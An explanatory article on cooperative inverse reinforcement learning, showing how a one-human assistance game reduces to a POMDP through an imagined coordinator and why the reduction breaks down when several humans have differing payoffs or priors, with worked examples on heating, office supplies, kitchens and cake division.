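# Why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning stops reducing to a POMDP when humans disagree

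## Assistance games and the decision models behind them

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an assistant that acts for a human without knowing exactly what the human wants. The human knows, and the assistant must learn it, mostly by watching what the human does. Artificial intelligence researchers developed the model as one answer to an old worry that a capable machine will pursue a wrongly specified objective. They also call it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), after inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out someone's goals from their behaviour. The usual form of the game has one human, who receives the same payoff as the assistant.

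Suppose two housemates share an assistant that runs the heating. One likes the room cool, the other likes it warm, and at the start the assistant knows neither preference. If only one of them lived there, a programmer could treat the assistant's job as planning by a single decision maker, with the housemate's preference as a hidden fact and each turn of the dial as evidence about it. With two housemates who disagree, this treatment fails in general. The difficulty comes from the payoffs and not from uncertainty alone, since a planner can in principle be unsure about two preferences just as it can about one. Explaining it requires some terms from decision theory and game theory.

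### Models with one decision maker

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes one decision maker who always sees the current state but only partly controls what happens next. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the example of a corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. With γ = 0.9, the value v of standing in the middle cell satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × v, so v is about 0.98.

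A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the decision maker has seen. In the corridor, the best policy is to step right from every cell. Solving an MDP means finding a policy that maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards, and a policy based only on the current state can achieve that maximum.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) the state is hidden. After each action the decision maker receives only an observation o, which occurs with probability Z(o | s′, a) when action a has led to state s′. For example, an object may be in one of two rooms, with a sensor that indicates the correct room 85% of the time. A policy must therefore map the whole history of actions and observations to an action, and that history grows with every step.

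The way out is to summarise the history in a belief: a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything the decision maker has done and seen. Bayes' rule carries the belief b forward to a new belief b′ after each action and observation:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state, the factor Z weights each state by how well it fits the observation, and the sign ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. In the two-room example, the probability of the left room starts at 0.5. One reading of "left" raises it to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. The two probabilities, one per room, replace the whole list of readings. In every POMDP, the current belief contains all the information from the history that is required to act optimally, so one can solve the problem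 as an MDP whose states are beliefs.

### Models with several decision makers

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) extended the POMDP to a team. In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), each decision maker acts only on its own private observations, and the team shares a single reward function that depends on everyone's actions. One of the paper's examples is a pair of robots that push a box together and lose time whenever they stop to communicate.

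Garrido-Merchán gives a small numerical example. A victim is behind one of two doors, and two rescuers each get a private signal that is right with probability 0.8. They score 10 together if both enter the correct door and −10 if both enter the wrong one, and they incur a penalty if they split up. When the penalty is 2, each should follow their own signal, for an expected score of 5.36; somebody who saw both signals could reach 6. When the penalty is 20, following the signals yields −0.4, and the pair does better to ignore them and always take the same door, for an expected score of 0. Different information can therefore lower the expected score even among people who want exactly the same thing. But they have no reason to disagree about how to rank pairs of policies, because they share one score, and a best pair exists.

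If the players don't share a common reward, the model is a partially observable stochastic game, in which each player i has a separate reward function R_i. Poker is an example, since the players hold private cards and one player's winnings are another's losses. In *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2004), Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues explain that this model reduces to a POMDP when there is a single player and to a Dec-POMDP when the reward functions are identical. They also point out that with more than one player, there is no shared belief to plan from, because each player can hold a different one, and each has to form beliefs about the others' plans as well as about the state.

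When players have different payoffs, the standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. "Strategy" is the game-theoretic term for a player's policy. An equilibrium can be a poor outcome for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both cooperate get 3 each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

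| Model | Decision makers | Payoffs | Information | What counts as a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | One | One reward | The state is visible | A best policy |
| POMDP | One | One reward | The state is hidden; observations give evidence | A best policy, based on the belief |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more | The same reward for all | Each has private observations | A best joint policy |
| Partially observable stochastic game | Two or more | A separate reward for each | Each has private observations | An equilibrium |

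### The game with one human

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace assistance games to two earlier works. Fern and colleagues studied "hidden-goal" MDPs in 2014, in which the human is part of the environment and simply behaves in some way that the assistant can interpret. Two years later, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the human a player who chooses a strategy as well. That difference matters, because only a player can decide to behave informatively. Their definition of a CIRL game is the tuple

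M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P_0, γ⟩

Here S, T and γ mean the same as in an MDP, except that the transitions T depend on both the human's action and the robot's. A^H and A^R are the sets of actions available to the human and to the robot (the assistant). Θ is the set of possible values of the preference parameter θ, which determines what the human cares about, and P_0 is a joint distribution over starting states and values of θ. The reward function R takes the state, both actions and θ, and returns one number.

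1. Chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from P_0.
2. The human sees θ. The assistant does not, though both know P_0.
3. At every step both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time.
4. Both receive the reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), and each sees what the other did.
5. Chance draws the next state according to T, and play returns to step 3.

In the heating example, θ would be the housemate's favourite temperature, but it can be much more complex. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for the video game Minecraft, where θ is the entire house the human has in mind, with more than 10^400 possibilities. They suggest that in a programming task, θ could be the set of tests the code has to pass.

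In step 4, the assistant earns the reward without observing it, since its policy may depend only on past states and actions. If it could observe the reward, it could often infer θ from it. Instead, its only evidence about θ is the human's actions, apart from anything it can infer from the starting state. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with repeated rounds in which the human moves first, the assistant responds, and θ may change between rounds. In this version the assistant does observe the reward it earned, and it still shares a common reward with the human.

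An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP because its two players have different information but share one payoff. It is an unusually simple one, since the only private information is a fixed parameter θ that the human learns at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this simplicity to prove that solving a POMDP gives the best pair of policies.

The common payoff also gives the human a reason to teach. In an example from the same paper, the human first makes two office items and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and, working alone, would make two of them, worth 1.02, instead of one item of each kind, worth 1. But a robot that expects humans to do what is best in isolation will conclude from two staples that θ is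 below one half, with an average of 0.25, and will produce 90 staples. Those are worth 45.9 to this human, while 50 of each would be worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the human's own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The robot has no reason to distrust the signal, because it shares whatever the human gains by shaping its belief.

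### The game with several humans

In their discussion of related work, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remarked that it would be interesting to study a robot that serves a group of humans with possibly competing objectives. They compared this to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good collective result. For some years the single human remained the standard case. CHAI's *2020 Progress Report*, from the Berkeley research centre where much of this work began, called this the simple case and noted that it can also represent all of humanity facing its machines, if each side is treated as a single unit. That treatment no longer works when even two people, such as housemates, want different things.

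Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, took up the suggestion in July 2020. A principal, in economics, is a person on whose behalf somebody else acts. A second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), followed in December. Both describe the general game in words and write out formally only a special case, in which the humans give demonstrations and the robot then acts. It is easy enough to put the general game into the notation of the CIRL tuple. There are N humans with preference parameters θ_1, …, θ_N, which chance draws at the start together with the first state. Human i sees θ_i and nobody else's parameter; the assistant sees none of them. States and actions stay public. At every step human i receives

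R_i(s, a^1, …, a^N, a^R; θ_i)

and the assistant's objective is a social aggregate W(R_1, …, R_N) of what the humans receive. With N = 1, and W simply returning the one reward, this is the CIRL game again.

The function W determines how the assistant trades one person's comfort against another's. Fickinger and colleagues mention the sum of the rewards, which philosophers would call utilitarian, and the minimum, which depends only on whoever is worst off. Aggregating at every step gives the same result as aggregating once at the end for the sum, but not always for the minimum. Suppose the cool-loving housemate is comfortable only on Monday and the warm-loving one only on Tuesday, and a comfortable day is worth 1 and an uncomfortable day 0. Someone is uncomfortable each day, so the daily minimums add up to 0, but each housemate's total over the two days is 1, so the minimum of the totals is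 1. The July paper combines the humans' rewards state by state and the December paper combines their totals over a whole course of action, so under the minimum the two can rank the same behaviour differently. After its definitions, the December paper works with the sum, which is the simplest case to keep in mind.

Even when the assistant maximises the sum, the players no longer share a payoff, because each housemate cares about only one term of that sum. Both papers describe the game as "no longer fully cooperative". In the table, it moves from the row for Dec-POMDPs to the row for partially observable stochastic games. In the office-supplies example, the human departed from the obvious action so that the robot would learn something useful to both. A housemate who likes a warm room can also depart from the obvious action, but to mislead the assistant, by turning the dial further than comfort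 requires so that the assistant overestimates how much warmth matters.

The July paper includes a small experiment on this. Two simulated humans each demonstrate a path through a 5-by-6 grid, and the robot pools the two paths, fits a single reward function to them and acts on it. The second human's preferences are fixed, with weights of 0.9, 1 and 0 on three features of the cells. When the first human cares only about the first feature, which the second human also values, the second human does best by demonstrating honestly. When the first human cares only about the third feature, to which the second is indifferent, the solver finds a misleading path that serves the second human better than an honest one. The robot in this test treats every demonstration as honest. The experiment therefore shows that an incentive to mislead exists, but not how much of it would remain if the robot expected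 exaggeration.

Assistants with several users are now ordinary products, but Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers train language models on conversations with one user, and that the chat interfaces they tested offer no separate roles for different people. When they gave 26 models several users at once, leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable once the users' aims conflicted. Citing Fickinger and colleagues, they define the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy. Somebody outside the model supplies the weights, and in the tests the utilities are also fixed in advance. This makes it a problem with one decision maker again, but leaves out the users' choices about what to reveal or exaggerate.

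## How one human's assistance game becomes a POMDP

An assistance game with one human has two decision makers, whereas a POMDP has one. If the human followed a fixed rule, the assistant could treat them as part of its environment, but this doesn't work if the human also chooses actions to teach the assistant. How much the assistant learns from an action depends on how it interprets the action, and its interpretation depends on which rule it expects the human to follow, so neither policy can be worked out before the other.

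In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) present a method that chooses all the players' policies together. A natural alternative is to start with a guess at the human's policy, find the assistant's best response, then find the human's best response to that, and continue until nothing changes. They point out that this procedure can stop at a pair of policies that neither player can improve alone, even though a different pair would be better.

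### An imagined coordinator

The method starts from an imagined coordinator that sees only what all the players see. Because the coordinator doesn't know any player's private information, it gives each player a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to every piece of private information the player might have. Each player then takes the action assigned to the information they actually have.

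Nayyar and colleagues illustrate this with two players who each see one public signal and one private signal and then act once. Every signal and every action has two possible values. A complete strategy lists an action for each of the four combinations of signals, so each player has 2^4 = 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator sees the public signal before choosing, so a prescription only has to give an action for each of the two values of the private signal. That leaves four prescriptions per player and 16 pairs for each value of the public signal, or 32 pairs in total. The coordinator still finds an optimal pair of strategies, because the expected cost is a sum with one term for each value of the public signal, and it can minimise the terms separately.

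When the players act many times, the coordinator issues new prescriptions at every step and keeps a common belief, which is a probability distribution over the state of the world and everyone's private information, given only what is public. After each step, the coordinator uses Bayes' rule to update this belief on whatever has become public, such as the players' actions. It can do this because it knows which prescriptions the players were using. For example, if the prescription was "turn the dial up if you like the room warm, otherwise leave it alone", the coordinator can infer from a turned dial that the player likes warmth, but it would infer the opposite if the prescription had been reversed.

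The coordinator is a single decision maker that receives observations, faces a hidden state and minimises one cost, so its problem is a POMDP. Nayyar and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to the original one. The coordinator can reproduce any strategies the players could adopt by issuing a series of prescriptions with the same expected cost. Conversely, the players can carry out any of the coordinator's plans without a coordinator, because the plan uses only public information and each player can repeat the calculation.

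### The coordinator in an assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this construction to the game with one human. Only the human has private information, θ, so the assistant's prescription is just an action. The human's prescription is a function δ that assigns an action to every possible value of θ.

| Part of the POMDP | Coordinator's problem in general | Assistance game with one human |
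|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | State of the world and all private information | The pair (s, θ) |
| Action | One prescription for each player | A rule δ from Θ to A^H, and an action a^R |
| Observation | Whatever has just become public | The human's action and the next state |
| Belief | The common belief | The visible state s and a distribution b over θ |
| Reward | The team's payoff | R(s, δ(θ), a^R; θ) |

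"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves (Theorem 1) that every CIRL game has a corresponding POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states. For any pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same total reward. The human and the assistant can also carry out any POMDP policy together, so an optimal policy in the POMDP gives them an optimal pair.

The number of hidden states is the important part of the theorem. In a general Dec-POMDP, the players keep receiving private observations, and the coordinator's hidden state must include everything each player has privately seen. If a human received one private yes-or-no signal per step, there would be 1,024 possible histories after ten steps, and the prescription would need an entry for each. In the assistance game, θ never changes, so the hidden part of the state doesn't grow.

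The belief update also becomes very simple. When the human takes action a^H under the prescription δ, the new belief b′ is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = a^H, and b′(θ) = 0 otherwise.

After seeing the human's action, the coordinator rules out every value of θ for which the prescription listed a different action, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The next state gives no further evidence about θ, because its probability depends only on the current state and the two actions.

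The assistant's belief about θ is therefore enough for optimal play. A best policy in a POMDP depends only on the belief, and the assistant sees exactly what the coordinator sees, so the distribution b in the table is the assistant's own belief. By Corollary 1 of the paper, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy depends only on the current state and this belief, and the human's depends on those and θ. Neither player needs to remember the order of past dial turns. The human does have to track the assistant's belief, but this is possible in principle because the belief depends only on public events and the agreed prescriptions.

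### Teaching with paperclips and staples

One can now work out where the limits of 41/92 and 51/92 in the office-supplies example come from. Suppose the robot will answer two staples with 90 staples, one of each with 50 of each, and two paperclips with 90 paperclips. Counting both players' items, a human with preference θ can then choose between three totals:

- Two staples lead to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ).
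- One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51.
- Two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ.

The best prescription picks the largest of these for every θ. Two staples are worth more than one of each when 92(1 − θ) > 51, or θ < 41/92. Two paperclips are worth more when θ > 51/92. In between, the human should make one of each. An expert who acts as if the robot did not exist compares only 2(1 − θ), 1 and 2θ, so they make one of each only at θ = 0.5.

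We still need to check that the robot would choose the responses just assumed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the robot will get no more evidence, as is the case here by the time it acts, it should maximise the reward for the average θ in its belief. After two staples, the robot's belief is spread evenly between 0 and 41/92, with an average of 0.22. Making 90 staples then has an expected reward of about 70, compared with 50 for making 50 of each. After one of each, the average is 0.5, so making 50 of each has an expected reward of 50, compared with 45 for making 90 of one kind. The robot therefore has no reason to change its responses, so the human still does best by following the prescription.

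Under this prescription the pair's expected total is about 69.3, compared with 69 if the human acts like an isolated expert and the robot interprets the items accordingly. The average gain is small because only about 11% of the possible values of θ lie between 41/92 and 51/92. Humans with those preferences gain 2.5 on average, and close to 5 if they are nearly indifferent between the two items.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated grid world. The human steered the robot during the first half of each episode, and the robot then had to act alone from a random position. An expert path went straight to the cell with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where the maximum was. An informative path passed through both areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot lost significantly less reward from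 not knowing the true preferences after informative paths, whether it had three features to learn about or ten. Teaching helped even though the robot interpreted every path as the work of a somewhat noisy expert rather than a teacher.

### The cost of prescriptions, and a way to avoid it

The reduction keeps the number of hidden states small, but it gives the coordinator a very large number of actions. A prescription for the human makes one choice among |A^H| actions for each of the |Θ| values of θ, which gives |A^H|^|Θ| possible prescriptions. Each of these can go with any action of the assistant, so at every step the coordinator has

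|A^H|^|Θ| · |A^R|

actions to compare. In the office-supplies example, rounding θ to the 21 values 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 1 would still leave 3^21 prescriptions for the human, or more than ten billion.

In the kitchen example from Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues' *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a human wants either a sandwich, made from two portions of bread and one of meat, or a tomato soup, made from one portion of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot doesn't know which. At every step, each of them prepares one portion of an ingredient or does nothing, so each has four actions. This gives 4^2 = 16 prescriptions for the human and 16 × 4 = 64 actions for the coordinator. Each additional recipe multiplies the coordinator's actions by four, so a third would bring them to 256.

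Most of these prescriptions are obviously bad, and Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid considering them. Value iteration, a standard method for solving POMDPs, works backwards from the last step. It builds conditional plans for the decision maker, such as "prepare meat now; if the human then makes tomatoes, make tomatoes too". For each plan σ, it stores an α-vector, which lists the plan's value in every hidden state. In an assistance game, a plan for the robot consists of an action a^R and a further plan v(a^H) for each action a^H the human might take.

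The human knows θ and sees s, so nothing in the hidden state (s, θ) is hidden from the human. Given the robot's plan, one can therefore read the value of each human action directly from the stored lists and keep only the best one. The updated value of the plan is

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ × max over a^H of Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) × α_v(a^H)(s′, θ)

The maximum is the new part. In an ordinary POMDP the human would follow a fixed rule, and this place in the formula would hold an average over what the human might do. (Equations of this kind, which compute today's value from tomorrow's, are known as Bellman updates.)

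When the robot's plan is fixed, the human's action under one value of θ doesn't affect the payoff under another, so the best prescription can be found by choosing the best action for each θ separately. In the kitchen with two recipes, this means comparing four actions for each recipe instead of 16 prescriptions. With six recipes, it means comparing four actions six times instead of 4,096 prescriptions. The calculation with paperclips and staples used the same method, taking the largest of three totals for each θ with the robot's answers fixed.

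Malik and colleagues prove that the new update still finds an optimal policy and that it makes each step cheaper by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|. They then measured the difference in a kitchen with two ingredients, where each player has three actions:

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions per step | Time with the standard update | Time with the modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
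| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With a third ingredient, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The same idea also improved approximate methods, which can handle larger kitchens. For example, one such method searches by random sampling. With four recipes, four ingredients and the same number of samples, it averaged 0.43 out of 1 using the standard update and 0.63 using the modified one.

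In the solutions, the human teaches the robot, although nobody explicitly programmed this behavior. In the kitchen with two recipes, the robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. A human who wants soup makes tomatoes, the one ingredient that the sandwich doesn't contain. A human who wants a sandwich waits instead of making bread, which goes into both recipes and could confuse the robot. Waiting doesn't delay the meal, since a sandwich has only three portions and two cooks can prepare four in two rounds. The robot can infer the human's choice from the pause, because someone who wanted soup would have made tomatoes. In the same experiments, when the human acted in isolation and the robot assumed this, the pair failed to make the right dish up to half the time.

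Assistance games remain hard to solve even with the modified update, because the robot must still plan over probability distributions and the number of conditional plans grows quickly with the number of steps. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this planning as still intractable for a robot that has to compute its strategy while working with someone, and looks for simpler strategies that preserve the cooperation.

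### Four premises

The reduction depends on four premises, and the shared payoff matters for all but one of them.

1. The players have one shared objective. The coordinator needs a single quantity to maximise, and the update by Malik and colleagues stores a single value for each hidden state, which serves as the human's payoff and the robot's at once. This premise is the shared payoff itself.

2. Every player is willing to follow the prescriptions. This follows from the shared payoff. Suppose that a human with a particular θ could do better by ignoring the prescription while the robot kept to its plan. The change would raise the robot's payoff by the same amount, so the coordinator would have prescribed it in the first place. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) states the general fact that an optimal pair of policies is always a Nash equilibrium when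 the players share a reward.

3. Private information consists only of fixed parameters. This premise concerns who knows what, and it has nothing to do with payoffs. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* studies games in which the human and the assistant still share a reward but can both keep receiving private observations. A coordinator can handle these games too, but the hidden state then includes the private histories, and the problem becomes as hard as a Dec-POMDP in general.

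4. The prescriptions in use are known, so that the coordinator can update the belief. Bayes' rule works in the same way whatever the players want. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, derive a similar update for players with separate costs, and it also requires the rules that the players are currently using. The shared payoff contributes a reason to think that the players really are using the prescribed rules, since none of them gains by departing from them.

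### Nobody can program the human

A willing player may still not know what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the reduction, in which a central planner computes both policies, assumes that somebody can program both the human and the robot to follow them, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggest that the solution might still help train people to be better teachers. They also distinguish finding an optimal pair of policies from solving the game. The optimal pair is the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ.

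Perfect coordination is a strong assumption even for players who want the same thing, because more than one code can work. With paperclips and staples, the human and the robot could settle on a reversed code in which two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". The human would then usually make the less useful kind, but only two items out of about ninety. If both players use the reversed code as well as possible, they average about 68.3, compared with 69.3 for the ordinary code, and neither can gain by switching alone. If the human uses the ordinary code while the robot expects the reversed one, the average falls to 24.8. They would average 51.5 if the robot ignored the human and always made 50 of each.

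Garrido-Merchán describes the same danger for systems that developers train in separate runs. Each run can produce an optimal pair with a perfect score, yet a player from one run may fail completely with a player from another. Developers can't detect this from the scores, so they have to test the two players together.

Malik and colleagues simulated a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes to test what happens when the human doesn't teach as the solution prescribes. When the human taught, the pair prepared the right dish more than 90% of the time, even if the human sometimes chose worse actions by mistake. The pair succeeded about 70% of the time when the human acted rationally but didn't teach, and about 40% when the human neither taught nor chose reliably. Much of the benefit therefore depends on whether real people teach. The researchers found some encouraging signs that people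 do in a pilot study, which they call very preliminary.

Another response is to let the human and the assistant each adjust their own policy over repeated rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for doing this without a central planner. In the long run, the players' average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy chosen in hindsight would have earned. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. But the human must follow one of these algorithms too, so the human still has to be programmed.

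### Several humans who agree

None of the four premises limits the number of humans. Nayyar and colleagues proved the coordinator result for any number of players who share one cost, and an assistance game can have many humans and still satisfy this condition. Suppose that N humans have private parameters θ_1, …, θ_N, and that all of them and the assistant receive the same payoff

R(s, a^1, …, a^N, a^R; θ_1, …, θ_N)

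When all the players share one reward, they form a team. The coordinator gives each human i a rule that maps Θ_i to that human's actions, and the hidden state lies in S × Θ_1 × … × Θ_N. The assistant's belief is now a distribution over all N parameters, and this belief and the current state are again enough for optimal play.

The two housemates would be a team if they both wanted to maximise their combined comfort, but each knew only their own favourite temperature. Say there are five possible temperatures, and each housemate and the assistant can turn the dial up, turn it down or leave it alone. The assistant has to consider 25 combinations of preferences. Each housemate has 3^5 = 243 possible prescriptions, so the coordinator has 243 × 243 × 3 = 177,147 actions at every step, compared with 729 if only one of them lived there.

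If the two housemates' preferences are independent at the start, they remain independent, because each housemate's action rules out some of that housemate's possible temperatures and leaves the other's unchanged. The assistant can therefore store its belief as two lists of five probabilities instead of one list of 25.

Adding a second human increases the computation needed, even when the two agree completely. The shortcut by Malik and colleagues requires a human who knows the entire hidden state, but neither housemate knows the other's favourite temperature. The stored values no longer determine a housemate's best action, because it also depends on what the other housemate will do, which depends on a preference the first cannot see. The coordinator can still solve the problem, but has to consider the prescriptions for both housemates together.

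The housemates in this team also have no reason to mislead the assistant. Suppose one values a cool room at 5 and a warm room at 0, while the other values a warm room at 3 and a cool room at 0. Both, including the one who will be cold, want the assistant to learn that cooling the room gives the larger total.

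## With different payoffs, no single joint policy is best

Now suppose each housemate cares only about their own comfort. A joint policy π specifies how the housemates and the assistant behave. It gives each housemate i an expected total payoff V_i(π), averaged over the preferences everyone might have. The value of a joint policy is therefore a list (V_1(π), …, V_N(π)) instead of a single number. Two lists such as (4, 1) and (2, 2) have no natural order, because the first housemate prefers the policy that gives (4, 1) and the second prefers the one that gives (2, 2).

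For a team, "the best policy" has one meaning. With different payoffs, it could mean any of the following:

- A joint policy is Pareto-optimal if every alternative that gives one human more gives another human less.
- It is best for the weights w_1, …, w_N if it maximises w_1V_1(π) + … + w_NV_N(π), where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.
- It is an equilibrium if no player gains by deviating alone.

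A team's best policy meets all of these definitions at once, but in the prisoner's dilemma different outcomes meet different definitions. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto-optimal. If the first player's payoff has weight w and the second's has weight 1 − w, the weighted sum is 3 for mutual cooperation and 5w when only the first player defects. Cooperation is therefore best for any w between 0.4 and 0.6, and outside that range the best outcome is for the player with more weight to defect alone. Mutual defection, the only equilibrium, is not best for any w.

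Some games also have several equilibria of very different quality. Garrido-Merchán works through a standard example in which a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Going to the opera together has payoffs (2, 1), going to football together has payoffs (1, 2), and an evening apart gives each of them 0. Both joint outings are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each person independently picks their own favourite with probability 2/3, so they end up apart with probability 5/9 and each has an expected payoff of only 2/3.

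### Why weights describe every Pareto-optimal policy

If the players can randomise, every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some set of weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves this for two people who choose a policy for a machine that will act for them. The argument is geometric:

1. Take any two policies π and π′. Before play starts, a random draw selects π with probability p and π′ otherwise, and everyone follows the selected policy to the end. Each person's expected payoff is then p times the payoff from π plus 1 − p times the payoff from π′.
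2. Plot each policy as a point, with one person's payoff on each axis. By mixing two policies, the players can reach every point on the straight line between them, so the set of achievable points is convex.
3. A Pareto-optimal point must lie on the edge of this set, since from any point inside it both people could still gain.
4. Through any point on the edge of a convex set, one can draw a straight line that leaves the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights, and no achievable point has a higher weighted sum.

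Suppose a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 12. If the robot can't randomise, halving the cake is Pareto-optimal, because every alternative leaves one of them with nothing. But halving is not best for any weights. If the weights sum to 1, halving has a weighted sum of 12, while giving the whole cake to the person with the larger weight has a weighted sum of at least 15. If the robot can toss a coin for the whole cake, Alice and Bob each expect 15, so halving is no longer Pareto-optimal.

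Conversely, a policy that is best for some set of weights must be Pareto-optimal if those weights are all strictly positive. Suppose instead that Bob's weight is zero and that Alice is full after half a cake. Giving Alice the whole cake then maximises the weighted sum, although halving it would have helped Bob without making Alice worse off. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) allows weights of zero when it states the equivalence, so its statement is slightly too strong for the definition of Pareto-optimality it uses.

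*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies the same geometry to AI models whose decisions affect many people. It assumes each person's utility is linear in a fixed set of features, so a single vector summarises how a model's choices affect everyone's welfare. The achievable vectors again form a convex set. For given weights, the best model's vector lies on the edge of this set, as far as possible in the direction of the weighted average of people's preferences.

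None of this determines the weights, and we can't tell from behaviour alone whose preferences are stronger. As Critch observes, a policy that serves one person and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, though two nations negotiating over a shared machine would be very unlikely to agree to it.

### The weighted-sum planner

Once somebody has fixed the weights, the assistance game can be treated as a single decision problem again. Imagine a planner who maximises the weighted sum and whom everyone obeys. If all the players share the prior P_0, the weighted sum of their expected payoffs is simply the expected total of one combined reward:

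R_w = w_1R_1(s, a^1, …, a^N, a^R; θ_1) + … + w_NR_N(s, a^1, …, a^N, a^R; θ_N)

This planner can use the coordinator's method unchanged, so the result is a POMDP. With equal weights, the problem is the same as for the two housemates who wanted to maximise their combined comfort.

Unlike members of a team, the housemates may now have reasons to deviate from the joint policy. Suppose a deviation would raise the first housemate's payoff by 3 and lower the second's by 5. A planner that weights their payoffs equally would reject it, but the first housemate would still want to make it.

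Malik and colleagues point out that even with one human, the robot's part of the solution is optimal only if the human always picks the optimal action. A single human who departs from the plan has made a mistake, but among several humans with different payoffs, even a perfectly rational one may depart from it on purpose.

### When the humans expect different things

People who want different things often also disagree about what will happen. The combined reward relies on a shared prior, and without one, fixed weights can leave everybody worse off. Critch and Russell show this with another cake, where a whole cake is worth 30 to each person and half a cake 20. Neither Alice nor Bob cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it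 is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can't give both people 27. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its colour. If her weight is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake, and between those values the robot halves it. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 the robot is indifferent between two of these options, but Critch and Russell show that no way of breaking the tie gives both people 27.

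Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy must instead change the weights as evidence comes in. It uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person, and after the observations o that follow the actions a, it gives person j a weight proportional to

w_j × P_j(o | a)

where P_j(o | a) is the probability that person j assigned to those observations in advance. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.9. This is above 2/3, so Alice gets the whole cake. If each had been only 60% sure of the colour, Alice's weight would have risen to just 0.6 and the robot would have halved the cake. That is also what the two would want, since the bet would then have been worth only 18 to each of them.

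*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) shows that this problem also reduces to a single POMDP. Its hidden state includes the result of an imaginary random draw that picks person j with probability w_j and determines both whose model of the world is correct and whose utility counts. The robot never sees the result. Its probability that person j was picked, updated by Bayes' rule, is that person's current weight.

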